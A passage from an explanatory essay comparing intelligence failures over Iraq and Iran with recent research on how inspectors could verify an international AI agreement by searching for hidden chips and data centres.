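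Other reforms dealt with analysis. A law passed in December 2004 required the agencies to set up ways of testing alternative explanations. It also created the post of director of national intelligence, whose office issued common analytic standards in 2007. These require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate assumptions from judgments, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier assessments. A 2015 revision assigned numerical ranges to words for probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. The 2002 estimate had said that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and readers had to guess what probability the agencies meant.

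In Britain, Butler recommended that the JIC not publish assessments in its own name. This would remove one of the obstacles Rovner identified, since a committee that has not published its judgments can revise them more easily. The Carnegie Endowment proposed protecting the head of American intelligence with a fixed term of about six years, like that of an independent central banker, but the president can still dismiss the new director at will.

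The WMD Commission also wanted teams of contrarian analysts who would be "licensed to be troublesome". Jervis was sceptical, because Israeli intelligence had used such a team before the war and found its arguments unpersuasive. He also cited research casting doubt on whether an appointed devil's advocate works as well as a colleague who really disagrees. He thought adequate reform was unlikely.

Most of these reforms improve how analysts write an estimate, but the failure of early 2003 was that nobody reopened an estimate already written. A rule that analysts must explain changes to their judgments has little effect if nobody asks for a new estimate.

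### Iran

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme raised many of the same questions. Jervis quotes Iran's president, who complained in September 2005 that a country usually cannot prove it is not seeking weapons: "How can you prove that you are not a bad person?" American officials attributed the lack of hard evidence to Iranian deception, as they had with Iraq. Jervis notes the parallel but considers Western suspicions of Iran justified.

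In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in 2003 and established that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. In November 2003 the agency reported that it had so far found no evidence that the undeclared work was connected to weapons. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, called this "impossible to believe". He turned out to be largely right about the facts. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003, and reported no credible indications of such work after 2009.

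American analysts had meanwhile shown that they could reverse themselves. In 2005 they judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In a new estimate published in December 2007, they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons work in the autumn of 2003. The estimate opened with an explanation of its terms for probability and confidence, and it set the old and new judgments side by side. Critics suspected the agencies of overcorrecting for Iraq, but the IAEA's findings in 2015 supported the estimate's main judgment.

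Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer monitoring under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. His main complaints were that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Like Cheney's last objection to Iraq, these complaints were about what the country might do later, which inspectors could not determine.

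Iran then exceeded the limits, and inspectors found traces of man-made uranium at places it had never declared. Its explanations did not satisfy them. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

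The evidence that Iran was building a weapon was much weaker. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the intelligence agencies still judged that it was not. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in June that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Trump said Gabbard was wrong.

In 2003 the American agencies backed the president's view and the IAEA contradicted it. In 2025 the agencies and the IAEA largely agreed, and the president rejected their conclusions. Political leaders can therefore discount a negative finding without distorting intelligence, and reforms that protect analysts from pressure cannot stop a president from ignoring them.

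Trump had a better case on Iran than Cheney had on Iraq, because the inspectors' negative finding covered less of the work needed to build a bomb. Making enough enriched uranium is the hardest part of that work and the easiest to detect. In Iraq the IAEA had found no sign of enrichment, so its negative finding covered the most important step. In Iran the inspectors had weighed the enriched uranium themselves. They had not found work on the weapon itself, but a small team can do that in ordinary offices and laboratories, so the lack of evidence was only weakly reassuring. A government could accept everything Gabbard and Grossi said and still fear how quickly Iran could build a bomb, though whether that justified an attack is a separate question.

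The bombing also made the uranium harder to trace, because inspectors lost access to the damaged sites and the IAEA could no longer verify where the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was. By 2026 Carnegie Endowment analysts were writing about a US–Iran war and a deal between the two governments. Anyone who checks Iran's account of its uranium has a firmer starting point than UNMOVIC had with Iraq's anthrax, because inspectors measured the uranium shortly before the bombing, whereas nobody knew whether the missing anthrax had ever existed.

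## 2023 to 2026: whether clean findings about hidden AI computing would be believed

Since 2023 researchers have been working out how governments could check compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Some fear that the most powerful AI systems could escape human control or help terrorists build weapons, and think that rival states might agree to limit or monitor such systems. Training one takes thousands of specialised AI chips running for months, so most proposals would have each state declare its large computing sites and let outsiders check them. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips or data centres. If they found none, other governments would have to decide whether to believe them.

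Nobody had signed such an agreement when the researchers wrote. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay published in August 2026, Daley imagined a deal requiring the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. He called the idea conditional but plausible. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari set aside whether a treaty is politically possible and asked what inspections it would need.

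Researchers look for hidden sites partly because of Iraq. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen it. He found no known major failure of the strengthened system. That record is encouraging, but he knew of only a few attempts to cheat, and undetected violations would not appear in it.

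### How inspectors would search

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing is used as the state claims and checking that there is no undeclared computing. A cheating state would choose whichever violation was less likely to be caught, so the whole system is only as strong as the weaker check.

Searching for hidden sites is probably a weaker check than monitoring known ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that the search had received less attention and would fail first as hidden sites got smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

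The proposals include several ways to find hidden AI computing. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. This is practical because the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the memory they need. Electricity companies could look for customers whose demand is high and barely changes between day and night. Satellite images could reveal unusual cooling equipment. Inspectors could visit suspicious buildings, and intelligence agencies and insiders could tell them where to go.

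How well this works depends mostly on size. Researchers measure computing sites in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia:

| Size (H100 equivalents) | Power | What an outside observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 150 megawatts | A very large building and power supply, which would be difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
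| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The main evidence on how well satellites can find data centres comes from a computer program that searched images for them. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Small sites are also harder to identify from electricity records. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, as do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, but a load of 0.1 megawatts could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses.

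All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state were, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think a cluster near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

### Chips without a known owner

The nearest thing to Iraq's material balance is a count of the world's AI chips. Using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million chips made and subtract those that Epoch had traced to an owner:

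**20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million**

The remainder is 22 per cent of the total. It includes about 1.12 million chips attributed to China and 3.36 million held by others, some of them known smaller companies. The two researchers think much of it could be traced too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, and they take that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The million is their judgement, since nobody has done the further tracing.

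The estimate is an upper limit and does not show whether a hidden cluster exists. A cluster that large would require one owner to have collected almost every untraced chip in one place. The chips may instead be spread among university laboratories, warehouses and small firms that never published their purchases. Blix's 5,000 litres of anthrax was also an estimate of the most that could exist. Ari Fleischer described 30,000 unaccounted-for munitions as munitions that Iraq possessed, and an official could as easily describe this estimate as "a million missing chips".

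The limit could also be too low, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Epoch had located only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million, though it had looked just for large sites. A well-known company could put some of its chips in a secret building, perhaps on its government's orders. Those chips would count among the 15.7 million with a known owner and would not appear in the million.

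Small errors in the total matter as well. A 1 per cent error in the count of chips made is about 200,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. In Iraq, a document that changed the count of chemical munitions by about 3 per cent worried first UNSCOM and then UNMOVIC. Three per cent of the chip count would be about 600,000 chips.

Chips are easier to account for than anthrax because, like Iraq's imported missiles, they are solid objects that come from very few suppliers. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using identifiers that are hard to fake. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if inspectors controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Chips already in circulation by then would be harder to account for, as Iraq's pre-1991 stocks were for Blix.

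### Insiders with something to gain

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way of detecting covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. On how agencies might look for secret projects, he cites Lord Butler's 2004 review, which is largely about how British agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons.

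Curveball was seeking asylum when he described the mobile laboratories. The promise of a new life abroad gives engineers a reason to come forward, whether their stories are true or invented. Baker and colleagues recognise that financial rewards could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when somebody can confirm the story independently. Under that rule Curveball would have earned nothing. His reports could still have misled analysts, so agencies would also need a rule about how much weight to give unconfirmed stories.

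The same researchers have a better answer to another problem in Iraq, where the government could see which scientists agreed to private interviews. They propose that a state regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the state could not tell who had talked. Employees could also check the parts of the state's declaration that concern their own work. The inspectors would meet their informants, whereas American analysts had to judge Curveball from another service's reports.

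If the scheme worked, silence would become evidence. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. Suppose that a secret project needed as many people, and that each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would report is:

**1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ = 0.94, or 94 per cent**

With thirty people it would be only 26 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could confine a project to a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance. AI systems are also doing more of the research, and Scher points out that once they can do most of it, a secret project will need little except chips. Builders, electricians and suppliers would still know about the site, though they might not know what it was for. People also would not decide independently in a state that punished their families.

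Governments would also have to accept silence as evidence that nothing is hidden. The CIA's dismissal of denials by thirty Iraqi scientists suggests they might not.

### Data centres on the seabed

Inspectors in Iraq found no underground weapons sites, but Blix admitted that nobody could look into every cave. A state hiding computers could use a mine, a disguised factory or the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could secretly train a large model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

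They concluded that it could, at great cost. Submarine cables can deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and seawater would cool the machines. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Microsoft ran a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, but it drew only 240 kilowatts and contained no graphics chips, the kind used to train AI. Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed would try to build something hundreds of times larger.

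Once such a site was running, it would be hard to find. A current of about 0.17 metres a second could spread its heat until the warming at the surface was indistinguishable from natural variation. An underwater microphone might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the microphone would usually have to be in the state's own territorial waters, where ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

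Construction would be easier to spot. Building the capsules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Satellites can be used to monitor shipyards and track ships, but they would not reveal work the state finished before monitoring began. Teague and colleagues judged the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, but did not rule it out.

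An estimate like this limits how much suspicion an unsearched place can justify. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 19 per cent chance of a large hidden site on land and a 1 per cent chance of one on the seabed. Inspectors with a 90 per cent chance of finding the site on land search there and find nothing. The chance of a seabed site rises slightly, to 1.2 per cent, while the chance of any hidden site falls from 20 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. Only a government that had strongly suspected the seabed beforehand could remain very suspicious. If it first mentioned the seabed after the search on land had found nothing, others would have reason to doubt that it had suspected it earlier.

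### How computing differs from Iraq's weapons

A site with 100,000 chips would be about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant, while a container of 100 chips would be more like the missing mustard shells, which could fit in a garage. Like "weapons of mass destruction", the term "hidden compute" covers things with very different chances of detection. A clean report should state what size of site it covers.

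Computing is also legal. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A shell full of sarin in Iraq would have been a violation in itself, whereas a room full of chips is one only if the agreement bans undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues would require states to make companies declare their large clusters, so inspectors would not have to prove what the chips were for. The Al Samoud 2 missile was a simple case because the rule limited its range, so inspectors did not have to prove its purpose either.

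Because computing is legal, almost every state will have innocent reasons for secrecy. Companies protect their designs, and armed forces and intelligence agencies run computers that they would not show a rival. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state would attract suspicion if it refused to allow underwater microphones along its coast. It would attract some, but a state with submarines to protect would probably refuse even if it had no hidden computers. American and British officials read too much into Iraq's secrecy because they did not know how many other things it was hiding.

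The amount of hidden computing that inspectors need to rule out can also shrink over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. In Iraq, by contrast, much of the nerve agent lost its strength in storage, so a missing tonne mattered less each year. Suppose that dangerous training needs at least 10,000 H100 equivalents, and inspectors correctly report that a state has no hidden site that large. If better algorithms reduce the need to 1,000, the report will still be accurate, but it will no longer rule out a hidden site large enough for dangerous training.

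Some limits are already too low for existing searches to verify. Among the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the strictest limits on training differ by a factor of 1,000, and one draft would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Research needs even less computing power. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100 equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so a search that found none would provide almost no evidence that none existed.

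Inspectors might still detect small hidden laboratories by monitoring large clusters. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need large clusters to test them. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which could come from secret research. The IAEA sampled rivers on a similar principle, looking for traces that might have travelled some way from their source. A state that did both the research and the training in secret would escape this check.

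### How much doubt a government will accept

Daley thinks the harder problem is political, and his main example comes from 1963. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political choices about how much doubt to accept, and neither followed from the science. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

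American opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This was physically possible, but they assumed that the geology, the digging and the secrecy would all favour the cheat, and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the treaty. Daley expects similar objections over AI, some exposing real flaws and others being "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

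He describes a loop that could make this worse. A state fears that inspectors will steal its secrets, so it limits what they can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use the doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI tools can speed up the loop, since a program that detects forbidden training in a stream of data may also reveal a laboratory's research schedule.

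The Iraqi record supports the part about rising demands. British officials told the Council that Iraq moved its weapons every 12 hours, which meant that an empty building proved nothing. But the demands on Iraq rose without any loop, because the Security Council had already given inspectors access to every site. A major power that joined an AI agreement voluntarily could refuse further access or leave, so unfounded doubt would be more likely to end the agreement than to start a war.

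Baker and colleagues had already published the main technical answer, which is to use several kinds of check at once. They describe six: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that a state would have to cheat in several different ways to defeat all six. They also propose limiting what inspectors learn, in the extreme case to a yes or no, which addresses the fear of spying.

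The arithmetic is in their favour if the checks are independent. Three checks that each have an even chance of finding a hidden site would together miss it only one time in eight:

**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125**

If all three found nothing, a government that had been 50 per cent sure that a hidden site existed should be only 11 per cent sure, while one that had been 95 per cent sure should still be 70 per cent sure.

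However, the six checks are not all independent when it comes to finding hidden sites. A sensor attached to a declared chip cannot detect an undeclared one, so the checks outside the chips depend on tracking where chips go, or on sealed servers that will not run unless they comply. Whistleblowers, interviews and much intelligence work depend on people who know about the site, so a state that frightens its citizens into silence weakens all three.

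The paper also says that states can be confident only after much more research, since many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not faced a determined attacker. According to the paper, checks based on staff could start soonest, but their effectiveness is unclear. Its answer to Daley therefore supports building and testing the system, but gives little reason to trust one today. Even a tested system would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept.

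### Remedies and the Iraqi record

Some of the possible remedies come from these proposals, and others are inferences from what went wrong in Iraq:

| Remedy | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Witness the destruction of chips and keep the records | Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips until their destruction. Preserving samples and records is an inference from Iraq |
| State the chance of detection before the search | Daley wants agreed evasion scenarios and stated margins of error. Testing inspectors with planted sites is an inference |
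| Agree what result would change minds | Daley wants states to define a serious breach in advance. Defining a satisfactory clean result is an inference |
| Inspect without an accusation | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| Judge the state as a whole | The IAEA's practice with nuclear material. Applying it to AI on fixed dates is an inference |

Having inspectors witness the destruction of old chips has the clearest support. New generations of AI chips appear every 12 to 18 months, so states will scrap old ones in large numbers. A state that shredded 200,000 chips in private would repeat Iraq's mistake of 1991, when it destroyed weapons in a way that left it unable to prove they were gone. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number before it was destroyed, keep some of the remains and give the state a copy of the record. This would not detect chips that a state had never declared,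 but it would protect an honest state from suspicion years later.

A stated chance of detection would have made the searches of 2003 harder to explain away. British intelligence had said only that inspectors "might" find evidence, so no result could contradict it. The IAEA's river survey did better, because it detected permitted medical substances, which proved that its methods could detect something. For AI, the parties could hide test sites and see how many the inspectors found. If they found seven out of ten sites of 10,000 chips, a clean search for real sites of that size should reduce a 50 per cent suspicion that one exists to 23 per cent. The real detection rate might be lower, because a state with more at stake could hide a site better than the testers did. Publishing the test results could also teach cheats what to avoid. Daley would let a panel that both sides trusted keep the methods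 secret and release the conclusions.

Agreeing in advance on what would count as a clean result addresses a fault in Resolution 1284, which promised Iraq sanctions relief for completing tasks that nobody had yet defined. In March 2003 Cheney could hardly name anything Saddam Hussein could do that would be credible. A government that had signed a list of sufficient results would at least have to explain why it was rejecting one. It could still reject one, as Trump did when he left the 2015 agreement with Iran while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

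Inspectors also need rules for unclear results. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for an explanation, then examine the site more closely, then demand more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases have the state switch off its computers while they investigate. A discovery like the empty warheads found in Iraq in January 2003 would call for one of these steps, but it would fall well short of proving that a state was cheating.

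Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that such rights tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful ally, and propose that anomalies in data such as electricity use or chip exports trigger inspections automatically. Iraq had plenty of accusers, but the governments that named its suspect sites had a stake in what inspectors found there. When British tips led to empty buildings, MI6 wrote that something else had often been hidden. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to stake its reputation on an accusation, but the trigger would miss a hidden site that had its own power station and caused no anomaly.

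The same paper predicts that governments will find it harder to dismiss the findings of an international body as politically motivated. The Iraqi case is a warning against relying on this. The IAEA was an international body, and Cheney dismissed its findings because of its past record.

The IAEA also weighs what it knows about a state as a whole. It checks whether the state's declarations are complete as well as correct, reads published research and receives tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, its knowledge of the country's decayed industry supported its search findings. Inspectors of AI could similarly compare a state's chip purchases, electricity supply, researchers and published models. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained improvements, which would work only if the state gave inspectors access to the models.

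Judging all the evidence together is risky because one source can affect several conclusions. In the American estimate of 2002, Curveball's story raised confidence about chemical weapons as well as biological ones. Inspectors would need to record which pieces of evidence share a source before combining them. They would also need fixed dates for reassessing their judgement, since neither the American nor the British agencies reopened theirs during the inspections of 2002 and 2003. A fixed date in early March 2003 would have made the Joint Intelligence Committee reconsider whether Iraq had the weapons, with the reports of Blix and ElBaradei in front of it.
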